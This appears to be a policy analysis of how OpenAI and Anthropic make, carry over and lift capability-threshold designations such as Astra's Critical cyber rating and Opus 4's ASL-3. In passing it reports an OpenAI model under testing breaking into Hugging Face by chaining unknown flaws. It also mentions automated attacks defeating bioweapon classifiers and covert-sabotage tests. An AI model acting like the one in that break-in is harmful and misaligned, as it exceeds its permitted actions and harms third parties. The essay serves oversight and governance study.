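The provisional designation mainly affected the timing of OpenAI's actions. On 7 August OpenAI was already testing whether its safeguards were "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities", so it was preparing to release a Critical model before it had decided that Astra was one. Nothing it published in September ties a particular safeguard to the confirmation. If the experts' attacks had failed, OpenAI would probably have released Astra with similar protections and a provisional label, as it did in biology.

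The restricted access may be an exception. On 7 August Altman wrote that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy and that Astra needed only a little longer (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Less than four weeks later the company reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a few testers. The confirmation may have prompted the restriction, but so may the state of the safeguards, which OpenAI expected to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

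The timing still mattered because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model can do damage while its developer is testing it. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have trained and tested Astra, which turned out to be Critical, under the older controls for another 25 days. This is the best practical argument so far for the "cannot rule out" rule, though one case cannot show how often the rule would raise a false alarm.

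Some critics thought even 7 August was too late. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, told *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI should have paused Astra after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). The two-week training pause partly addressed his criticism because it covered some of Astra's training.

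It is unclear whether OpenAI could have confirmed the designation sooner. Because it announced the designation and the adequacy of its safeguards on the same day, it never had to announce the halt to development that its framework requires at Critical. One decisive attack took 41 hours and the other less than 12, but OpenAI does not say when it ran them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it already knew that Astra was Critical when it restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the test dates.

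## Deciding whether a later model keeps the designation

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Fourteen months later it gave Astra the same provisional status. Such a designation applies to one model and does not settle what the developer should do with the next. The developer can follow a written rule, reason from how the two models compare, or keep the designation because nobody has a strong reason to revisit it. Published documents contain few written rules and many examples of the other two approaches.

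### Retesting under Anthropic's 2025 policy

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic did not have to test every new model fully. It first asked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model could qualify in either of two ways:

- Its results on automated tests in risky fields showed a fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning an improvement as large as training the older model with four times the computing power would bring.
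- Six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit the increase to less than fourfold until the ASL-3 measures were in place.

Anthropic based the second condition on elapsed time because it could not measure those improvements directly. The time limit would probably have been reached first, since a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months at the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its 2026 policy. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter one pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round three days late.

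Anthropic compared each release with the last fully tested model, so small steps added up. It could skip full testing for a release with three times that model's effective compute, but if the next release doubled that to six times, Anthropic had to test it. This partly addresses OpenAI's worry that many minor improvements could carry a model over a threshold unnoticed.

However, the rule only determined when to test. Anthropic wrote that a model below the trigger needed no further testing, but not which safeguards it should have. If the last tested model was under ASL-3, a slightly better one would presumably stay there. But a much weaker model is not "notably more capable" either, so it was also exempt from testing, and Anthropic would have needed another way to decide whether it belonged under ASL-2. After May 2025, even the point of comparison was unclear, because Anthropic had fully tested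 Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together and placed them under different standards.

One clause extended a consequence of the designation to later models. Until the ASL-3 security measures were ready, it banned only the training of comparable or stronger models, including any with equal or higher effective compute. Anthropic would therefore have had to pause such training even without a new finding about weapons.

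Anthropic also had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. That review covered whether they were suitable and working. The policy had no review to determine whether Opus 4 had needed them.

### What the later texts add

Anthropic's current policy ties the ASL-3 protections more to the company than to any one model, so Anthropic does not have to designate each new model to keep them running. But the policy gives no test for deciding that a small model is far enough below the threshold to go without them.

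Anthropic now publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It has not replaced the old factor of four with another number. Its Risk Reports cover every publicly available model, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping. A reader looking for one model's status at an old threshold may therefore find only a conclusion about a group.

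The closest thing to a written rule for carrying a designation over to later models was Anthropic's promise to produce a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That comparison point was fixed, and the promise did not require a finding that the new model had crossed any threshold. It was easy to make because the safeguard was only a document. Anthropic has never published an equally plain statement about its filters.

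OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar provision. It does not require a new safeguards report for a deployment whose risks an existing report already addresses. Once OpenAI has written a report for High in biology, a later model with the same protections may not need its own. OpenAI does not commit to a new finding that the later model is High, and it does not say that the model inherits the earlier status.

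OpenAI can reopen an old assessment when new data appear, according to The Decoder's account of the framework, but it has no duty to do so at set times. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not settle whether a later model keeps the designation either. It describes OpenAI acting cautiously when it could not rule out that a model had reached "a new threshold", and the second model at High does not reach a new one. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Axios reported would be a natural place for a rule on this.

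Google DeepMind's alert thresholds raise the same difficulty. A score that triggers an alert applies only to the model tested. If its successor also gets extra protections, readers still need to know whether the successor triggered the alert itself.

### When a status carries over by reasoning

Even without a rule, some conclusions about an earlier model hold for a later one. Which conclusions hold depends on whether the later model is at least as capable at the dangerous task.

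| Finding on the earlier model | Later model at least as capable | Later model weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed above the threshold | Above it | Open |
| Unresolved | Unresolved, unless better evidence now excludes it | Open |
| Excluded | Open | Below it |

The first row follows from the lower value, L, that testers have demonstrated. If the old model reached T, a model with all of the old one's capabilities also reaches T. The bottom row follows from the upper value, U, in the same way.

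The middle row is less secure. A provisional designation reflects what testers could show about a model, and a better test could show more about its successor. Suppose a developer could not rule out that one model had crossed a threshold because its only test was saturated. The developer then builds a harder test, and the next model fails it badly. The developer may now have better grounds for applying ordinary safeguards to the next model, even if it is more capable than the first. A developer that extends a provisional designation without retesting therefore assumes that its evidence has not improved.

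All the entries also depend on comparing the relevant abilities. A new version that writes much better code may be no better at explaining why a batch of cells died, so an overall improvement in benchmarks is not enough to carry over a biology designation. The developer has to show, or at least argue, that the new model matches the old one on the skills that led to the designation.

### Designations from 2025 to 2026

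The table covers the main Anthropic and OpenAI models for which the companies gave a reason.

| Model | Threshold and status | Reason | Relation to earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3, provisional | Clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests | First at this threshold |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3, excluded | More modest gains than Opus 4 | Own tests, released beside Opus 4 |
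| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, provisional | Earlier models were already close | First at this threshold |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model), August 2025 | High in biology, provisional | Precaution, without definitive evidence | "Similarly to ChatGPT agent" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, November 2025 and February 2026 | ASL-3 protections; CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 excluded | Mostly staff and expert judgement | Protections continued; the hard decisions concerned higher thresholds |
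| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, provisional | Precaution | First at this threshold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | High in cybersecurity, "assessed at" | Evaluated and placed below Critical | Grouped with other earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, confirmed | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | First at this threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High in biology, provisional | Four new tests against published marks | Same status as earlier models, with fresh scores |
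| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI reported exploits for 948 kernel flaws | Same rating as Astra |

#### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a router that chooses between them. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, as it did with ChatGPT agent. It also says it has no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

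"Similarly" here compares two decisions. OpenAI does not claim in that passage that the two models are equally capable in biology, which the reasoning above would require. The designation also did not follow the product line. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, which it had released below High, so gpt-5-thinking could not have inherited the designation from o3.

The same card has some indirect evidence that the decision was right. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major factual error than o3. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent had found errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back months, so a model that makes fewer of them is probably more useful to a novice. But the conversations were not about pathogens, another AI model did the grading, and the comparison was with o3, not ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not cite this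 figure as a reason for the decision.

OpenAI also applied results from one version to another. It did not repeat its safety evaluations on the "pro" setting, which runs gpt-5-thinking with more parallel computation, because it considered the existing results "strong proxies". This is a fair way to check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it would be a poor way to exclude a capability threshold, since extra computation should make the model better at hard tasks. OpenAI says it tests capabilities at the highest settings.

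#### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol

In December 2025, before it had designated any model High in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. As evidence, it cited the rise in scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a prepared target. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

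This presumption committed OpenAI to preparing and testing for High, but it did not designate any model as High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this field, as a precaution. Any models it released between the December statement and then did not have that status.

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for extended periods. OpenAI therefore has reason to expect later models to stay at High, because a developer is unlikely to release a successor that can only work for shorter periods. He also said that any defended environment would catch this kind of brute-force attack "pretty easily", so the trend alone was weak evidence of how close the models were to Critical.

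In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and assessed them at High, not Critical. Unlike the sentence about GPT-5, this statement at least refers to testing. But it covers several models at once and no longer mentions that GPT-5.3-Codex's designation was precautionary. OpenAI may have confirmed the level by then, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results in Irregular's tests on real software are decent evidence of hacking ability. The qualification may also simply have dropped out as one model followed another.

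#### Astra and after

Astra's biology designation shows that a developer can keep a designation and still test whether it applies. The designation stayed provisional, but OpenAI published new scores beside the thresholds for High, so outsiders can see the basis for it, which they can't do from the sentence in the GPT-5 card.

Astra's cybersecurity rating should be the easiest kind to carry over to a later model, because OpenAI confirmed it. Any later model that can do what Astra did is also Critical, without any argument about the limits of testing. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and reported new exploits. According to Mathur, GPT-6.2 Astra also solved UK AISI's hardened simulated network, so on that test the evidence for rating it Critical is at least comparable to the evidence for its predecessor.

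### Models left outside

A developer that designates its strongest model must still decide whether to designate the weaker models it sells alongside it. The table of inferences can't be used to make this decision, because a stronger model's unresolved status implies nothing about a weaker one. The developer therefore needs a separate case for each weaker model.

Anthropic's advance decision to protect its most advanced model did not cover Sonnet 4. In a footnote to its ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements over Sonnet 3.7 were "noteworthy" but "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". This claim is stronger than Sonnet 4's virology scores support. The better argument is that Sonnet 4 was closer to Sonnet 3.7 than to Opus 4, but that argument holds only because Anthropic had already cleared Sonnet 3.7.

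Anthropic released its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025, while its strongest models remained under ASL-3. OpenAI distinguished between models within a single product, naming only gpt-5-thinking in its designation and not gpt-5-main. A narrow designation like this spares users of cheaper, weaker models from wrongly blocked requests. But it makes correctly excluding the weaker models more important, because an attacker will use whichever model is capable enough and least protected. Anthropic's interim measures in 2025 included sending sensitive questions to a weaker model, which is safe only if that model is below the threshold.

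Anthropic noted in 2025 that a developer might find it difficult or impossible to pass the ASL-3 tests against misuse after publishing a model's weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A developer that cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold therefore has to keep the weights private, because it could not keep stricter protections in place after publishing them.

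OpenAI faced this choice with gpt-oss, two open-weight models that it released two days before GPT-5. It fine-tuned the larger one to see how far an attacker could push its biology and hacking capabilities, and concluded that the model stayed below High. OpenAI did not rule out High for GPT-5, a stronger model that it controlled. The two decisions are consistent, but the gpt-oss decision carried more risk because OpenAI could never recall the models if it was wrong.

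### What inheritance saves and what it loses

Keeping the designation saves a lot of testing time. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took more than a year, while Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within three months of each other. No developer could run such a trial for every model. A developer that accepts that the old threshold is unresolved can have its testers work on the next threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

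Keeping the safeguards also takes less effort than introducing them, which is a sound reason to keep a designation even without new evidence about the model. In the earlier calculation, safeguards that cost 1 and averted a harm of 50 were worth applying above a probability of 2%. If half of that cost was the work of building the filters, keeping them for the next model costs only 0.5, and the cut-off falls to 1%. The developer would then need to be 99% sure the filters were unnecessary before leaving them off the second model, compared with 98% for the first.

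For the same reason, a designation can persist without anyone learning whether it was correct. In the earlier example, twenty models with a 5% chance each of being above the threshold implied one true case on average. If all twenty are designated because of the same unresolved question, such as whether a chatbot can make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill, the errors are no longer independent. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that none of the twenty needed the safeguards and a 5% chance that all of them did, so the twenty releases provide no more information than the first.

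Late studies of old models can still help, but mainly when they find danger. If the novices in the 2025 trial had done far better with AI, that would have been strong evidence about every later model at least as helpful, and developers could have confirmed their provisional designations. A clean negative result would not have settled whether stronger successors were dangerous. The slowness of such studies, which Anthropic complained about, is therefore a serious problem for anyone trying to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but much less of a problem for anyone trying to confirm that it has.

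Later accounts of the decision tend to leave out the original doubt. In December 2025, five months after OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent, Axios wrote that the product "did indeed rate 'high'". A reader who relied on that sentence would have counted each later High model as another confirmed case.

Inheritance can also hide how far a model has moved above the old threshold. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted two critics who thought the OpenAI model involved had already met the Critical criteria. A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's specific questions about the models.

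The critics' reading is plausible but not conclusive, because the attack was on one company and outsiders could not tell whether its defences counted as hardened. OpenAI could have answered the critics better than anyone. If its justification for not re-examining High is that it is watching Critical closely, it should be able to explain promptly why a model that has just broken into another company is still below Critical.

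Developers could avoid most of the work of retesting and still keep a more complete record by adding three facts to each system card: which earlier model's status the new model takes over, whether that status was provisional or confirmed, and when the developer last ran tests aimed at the relevant threshold. This would not require new experiments or reveal anything useful to an attacker.

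## Lifting a designation: what evidence would do it

When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it also described how it might reverse the decision. Anthropic wrote that it would continue testing the model and "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. In its longer report on those protections, it said that it might then return to ASL-2. Neither company's framework has a clause on withdrawing a designation, so these statements are the closest equivalent.

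Anthropic's announcement set no deadline and named no test, and the word "may" lets the company keep the protections even after a finding in the model's favour. Its condition is also looser than the one in the policy then in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently below" a threshold, with room for improvements in the months after testing. A model just below the threshold would meet the announcement's condition but not the policy's. Anyone judging whether a designation should end ought to apply the stricter condition.

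### What has happened since

Anthropic's later statements give no indication that it has cleared Opus 4. As of 26 May 2026, its public log of policy changes had no entry withdrawing ASL-3 from any model, but this is weak evidence because the log has no entry for activating ASL-3 either. Stronger evidence is that the company was still improving the protections. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tried an automated attack system on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 pairings of question and classifier, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests. This shows that Anthropic still relies on the classifiers, but not that Opus 4 in particular needs them.

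Anthropic did not lift the CBRN-3 designation in September 2026 when, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*, it said that older models, including Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. CBRN-3 concerns novices, and Anthropic added that the safeguards on those models were mostly there to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It did not say that this worry had gone away. Anthropic could no longer give the assurance about sophisticated users for its newest models, and it had restricted a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons.

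OpenAI's biology designation has lasted from ChatGPT agent in July 2025 to Astra in September 2026, when it was still provisional. Some developer may nonetheless have lifted a designation. A company could drop a filter from an ageing model without announcing it, and few outsiders would notice.

### A pledge that no longer depends on one model

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The specific measures may change, but Anthropic says they will stay at least as robust and that it will publish updates in its Risk Reports. The plan applies to the company's protections regardless of what any particular model can do, so it would stand even if a study cleared Opus 4.

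Anthropic could presumably move one old model down a level and leave the rest where they are, since it still uses the ASL labels to tell apart the safeguards on its existing models. It would no longer have to show first that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it makes a lasting change to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it has to report the change and should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that the risk does not rise significantly. Anthropic could meet the condition on risk by pointing out that hardly anyone still uses the model, without having learned anything about what the model can do.

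To drop the protections altogether, Anthropic would have to change its policy and publish the change, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a higher bar than in 2025, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could clear a model themselves. The new arrangement seems sensible for filters, which are cheap to run, but it gives Anthropic little reason to pay for a study that could show the filters are unnecessary.

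### Reasons a developer could give

A developer that wanted to lift a designation could offer evidence about the model, or reasons that change the question the designation was meant to answer.

| Reason | What it concerns | What the developer would have to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with people | The model | The largest plausible uplift is below a margin fixed in advance | Size, cost and time |
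| Failure at a necessary step | The model, and an assumption about attackers | Nobody can skip the step or get help with it elsewhere | Newer tools may supply the missing skill |
| Removal of the dangerous knowledge | A new version of the model | Fine-tuning, documents and web access do not bring the ability back | The model can look up what it no longer knows |
| A revised threat model or threshold | The question | The old definition was wrong, whichever model it applies to | The developer writes the definition |
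| Similar models freely available | The question | Those models are equally useful for the dangerous task and have no protection | Every developer can point to the others |

#### Failure at a necessary step

Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections described the routes to a weapon as prone to failure, frequently with "one or more bottleneck steps". Test results showing that Opus 4 is no help with one of those steps would be the quickest evidence to collect, and within weeks the company would have a case for lifting the designation.

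Opus 4 received its designation partly because it did well on tests of this kind, so the new evidence would have to come from an untested step or a much harder test. Such evidence also goes out of date. In May 2025, an attacker who lacked a skill that Opus 4 could not supply may have been stuck. A year later, the same attacker could use a newer model for that step and Opus 4 for the rest. The developer might answer that an attacker with the newer model hardly needs Opus 4. That is probably true, but it is a claim about what else is available rather than about Opus 4.

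#### Removing the knowledge

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training text (data filtering) or further train a finished model to remove particular knowledge (unlearning). Both produce a model with different weights, so strictly speaking, the original keeps its designation and the developer has to establish the new model's status separately.

Testers then have to determine whether the knowledge is missing from the model or merely absent from its answers. As in any test meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, they should fine-tune the model themselves. If a short round of fine-tuning on textbooks restores the ability, the developer has not removed much. Testers should also give the model the relevant papers and web search, because a model that is good at finding and combining sources can make up for gaps in its knowledge.

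Removing the knowledge would therefore help most in a model without search tools and least in the agents that companies now sell. If the removal held up under fine-tuning, though, it would still work after the developer had published the weights, which no filter does. It would also deny the knowledge to honest biologists, and the developer could not restore access for individual users as it can with a filter.

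### How large a trial would have to be

To lift a designation, a trial has to exclude a dangerous effect, so its designers start from the smallest effect that would worry them. Suppose that 6% of novices complete the work without the model, close to the 6.6% in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and that the developer wants to exclude a rise to 12%. Assume that the model in fact makes no difference. The developer accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model that really does raise the rate to 12%, and wants an 80% chance of clearing one that has no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

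n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2 × 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.06² ≈ 194.

1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the difference between the two groups varies by chance, and 0.06 is the six-point rise to be excluded.

That makes nearly 390 people, about two and a half times as many as in the earlier trial. At the same cost per person, the total would be about $4.8 million instead of $1.9 million. Even then, the result would depend on a few people. If the model had no effect, about 12 people would succeed in each group. If exactly 12 succeeded without the model, the developer could clear the model if 15 succeeded with it, but not if 16 did.

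Small changes in the assumptions move the number a long way.

| Assumption changed | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 194 |
| 90% chance of clearing a model with no effect | about 270 |
| Exclude a rise to 9% instead of 12% | about 775 |
| The model really raises success from 6% to 8% | about 500 |
| Exclude a doubling of the ratio, not a six-point rise | about 400 |
| Easier task: 20% succeed without the model, exclude 40% | about 50 |

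The fourth row is probably the most realistic. A model that helps a little is more likely than one that does not help at all, and a trial designed on the assumption of no effect would often fail to clear such a model. The last row is less useful than it looks, because a task that one novice in five can already finish is a weaker test of the step that stops most novices.

In the fifth row, a rise from 6% to 12% is a doubling, but equating a six-point margin with a doubling assumes the 6% is known. The trial has to estimate that lower rate too, and with so few successes the estimate is imprecise, so the ratio of the two success rates is also uncertain.

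The choice of statistical method affects what existing results can exclude. By the simple formula, the 2025 trial excludes a six-point rise, because the upper limit of the difference is about five points. A method better suited to such small numbers puts the limit at just over six, so it does not exclude that rise. The interval that Hong and colleagues published for the ratio runs up to 2.62, so it does not exclude a doubling. A developer that could choose its method after seeing the data could therefore claim an exclusion or deny one.

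#### What a clean result would be worth

With the 194-person design, a model that has no effect passes 80% of the time and a model that doubles success passes 5% of the time, so a pass is 16 times as likely for the first. If the developer had put the chance that its model was above the threshold at 10%, a pass would lower it to about 0.7%. A starting estimate of 20% would fall to about 1.5%.

In the earlier example, filters a company had already built were worth keeping at anything above 1%. So after the same result, the first developer could switch them off and the second should leave them on. This assumes that doubling a novice's success in a laboratory is the same as crossing the threshold, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the participants used the model about as well as an attacker would.

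### The model is gone before the result arrives

A larger trial would hardly be faster than the 153-person one, so it would run into the problem Anthropic described, that stronger models come out before the study ends. A reassuring result would clear the tested model and any weaker one, but not the newer model most customers would be using by then.

Developers could shorten the wait by reusing results from an earlier group that worked without AI. If a large trial had established that 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the next study would need only a group using the new model, and by the same formula about 97 people would be enough. But search engines now include AI answers, so later novices may do better without a chatbot than the earlier results suggest, and the study would wrongly attribute that improvement to the new model. That error would at least make the developer too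 cautious. Recruiting weaker novices for the later group, or giving them worse teaching or a worse laboratory, would make the developer not cautious enough.

A study of an outdated model is still worth finishing. If a trial cleared Opus 4, Anthropic could compare weaker models with it, as it compared Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7. A small, cheap model released in 2027 might then pass easily, which would benefit its users.

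### Reasons that change the question

Sometimes new evidence concerns the threat rather than the model. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed uncertainties it would keep reviewing, including how long an attacker needs access to a model to benefit from it, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the route to a weapon is. If attackers turned out to need months of steady use, for example, monitoring and account bans might catch them without a filter on every answer. That finding could justify lighter safeguards on every model at the threshold, so it belongs in the policy rather than in one model's system card.

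Anthropic has withdrawn a trigger on such grounds before. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first considered, called for ASL-3. No model had a designation to lose, but the change would have released any model over the old threshold from the stricter standard, even though its abilities were the same.

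The same could happen with any rewording, including the May 2026 revision of Anthropic's upper biological threshold. A developer can report the model's status under both the old and new wording for at least one release, so that readers can tell whether a change in status came from the model or from the rewording.

#### When similar models are free to download

A seemingly strong argument for lifting a designation is that a filter on Claude stops nobody if anyone can download an equally capable model without one.

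Whether the release of a strong open model can lift a designation depends on the baseline in the definition. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 measures were aimed at help that goes beyond "what is already possible without large language models", and OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021. A new open model would not lift a designation under either baseline, because both comparisons exclude it. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a different baseline for safeguards, which had to make attackers unlikely to get answers that greatly increased their ability to cause harm "relative to other available tools". Those tools include strong open models, so the release of one would have weakened the safeguard requirement but left the designation in place.

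In the earlier calculation, free alternatives leave p unchanged but reduce H, the harm that the safeguards avert. If nine in ten attackers would use the other model instead, H falls from 50 to 5 and the cut-off rises from 2% to 20%. A company could reasonably run lighter filters on that basis, provided it keeps saying that its model may be dangerous.

Version 3.4 partly guards against abuse of this argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on that comparison while the risk across the industry is high, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison is a major part of a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic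 gave separate judgments of the absolute risk from automated research and the risk its models added, and thought both were very low. A biology section could also judge the two separately.

The remaining problem is that if five companies have equally capable models behind filters and one drops its filter, the other four can argue for dropping theirs because an unprotected model is available. A developer that uses this argument should therefore name the other model, test it on the same tasks, and say whether it would restore its own filter if that model disappeared.

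### Changes that look like lifting

Developers often adjust their safeguards without reaching any new conclusion about a model, most commonly by narrowing a filter. Before launching its classifiers, Anthropic reduced the number of legitimate requests they wrongly blocked, and it planned to keep reducing that number. Blocking fewer harmless questions while still blocking the same harmful ones improves the filter, but the model behind it is still at the threshold.

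*Trusted access* removes the classifiers for some people, such as the vetted users Anthropic exempts. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that other controls gave equivalent assurance for those users, and it kept the right to switch the classifiers back on. The exemption depends on who the user is. If the company had decided that the model was harmless, it could have exempted everyone.

Retiring a model doesn't remove the reason to protect it, because the weights still exist and a thief could run them without any filter. Anthropic's 2025 policy also covered storage, so Opus 4 would have needed ASL-3 security even if its weights sat unused on a disk. A developer can end this duty by deleting the weights, but then no one can ever run the study that would have settled whether the model needed the designation.

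Safeguards can also lapse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a Risk Report in which Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered these chats for 11 months. The designation did not change during that time. Those months don't show that the models are safe without the filters, because contractors paid to rate a model's answers are a poor sample of attackers. The record should list the designation and the state of the safeguards separately, since a reader who saw only that the models were "under ASL-3" would have assumed that the filters were on.

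### Making a designation reversible from the start

A developer could settle most of these questions on the day it makes a provisional designation, before it knows which answer would suit it. The text need not be long. For a model like Opus 4 it might read:

> We are treating this model as having reached the novice weapons threshold because we cannot rule out that it has. The open question is whether the model can make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill. We will withdraw the designation if a preregistered trial, using a version of the model that does not refuse, shows with 95% confidence that the model less than doubles the share of novices who complete the core tasks. An outside reviewer must also agree that the tasks match our account of the threat. Withdrawal will apply to this model and to models we have shown to be weaker at the same tasks. We will restore the designation if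 new tools or fine-tuning methods raise the model's score on our laboratory tests by a fifth. We will review the evidence every year and publish the result.

The doubling and the fifth are only examples. A developer would have to defend its own figures and, more importantly, choose them before the results come in.

Anthropic already writes conditions like this for related problems. Its 2025 policy required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were working within an acceptable range of risk. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic included a table of the assumptions behind its argument that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage, each with an observable sign that the assumption had failed. One assumption is that progress is gradual, and the sign of failure is a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and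 error) as the last. Another is that new models will not be much better at covert harmful action, and a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of this ability, "would clearly be reason for concern". A similar table for a biological designation would show readers what would end it and what would bring it back.

Anthropic has a reason to resist the clause above. When it stopped using tests fixed in advance, it argued that such tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires, and that its best tests change often. That is a fair objection to naming a particular quiz or score, but the clause instead fixes the size of the effect to be excluded, the confidence required and the person who checks. The developer can keep improving the tasks until it registers the trial. The trigger for restoring the designation depends on existing tests, however, so the developer would have to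 update it when the tests change.

Written criteria for lifting a designation also tempt companies to repeat trials until one passes. Each trial of the size worked out above has a 5% chance of clearing a model that doubles novices' success. A company that ran five and published only the most favorable would have a 23% chance of clearing such a model. Companies should therefore register every trial before it starts and count the failures along with the successes.

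A designation should not expire at the annual review just because there is no new evidence. If it did, a developer could lift it by doing nothing, and the burden of proof would shift to whoever thought the model was dangerous. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, that burden should stay with the developer, so the safeguards stay in place if no study is done that year, and the review need only record that fact.
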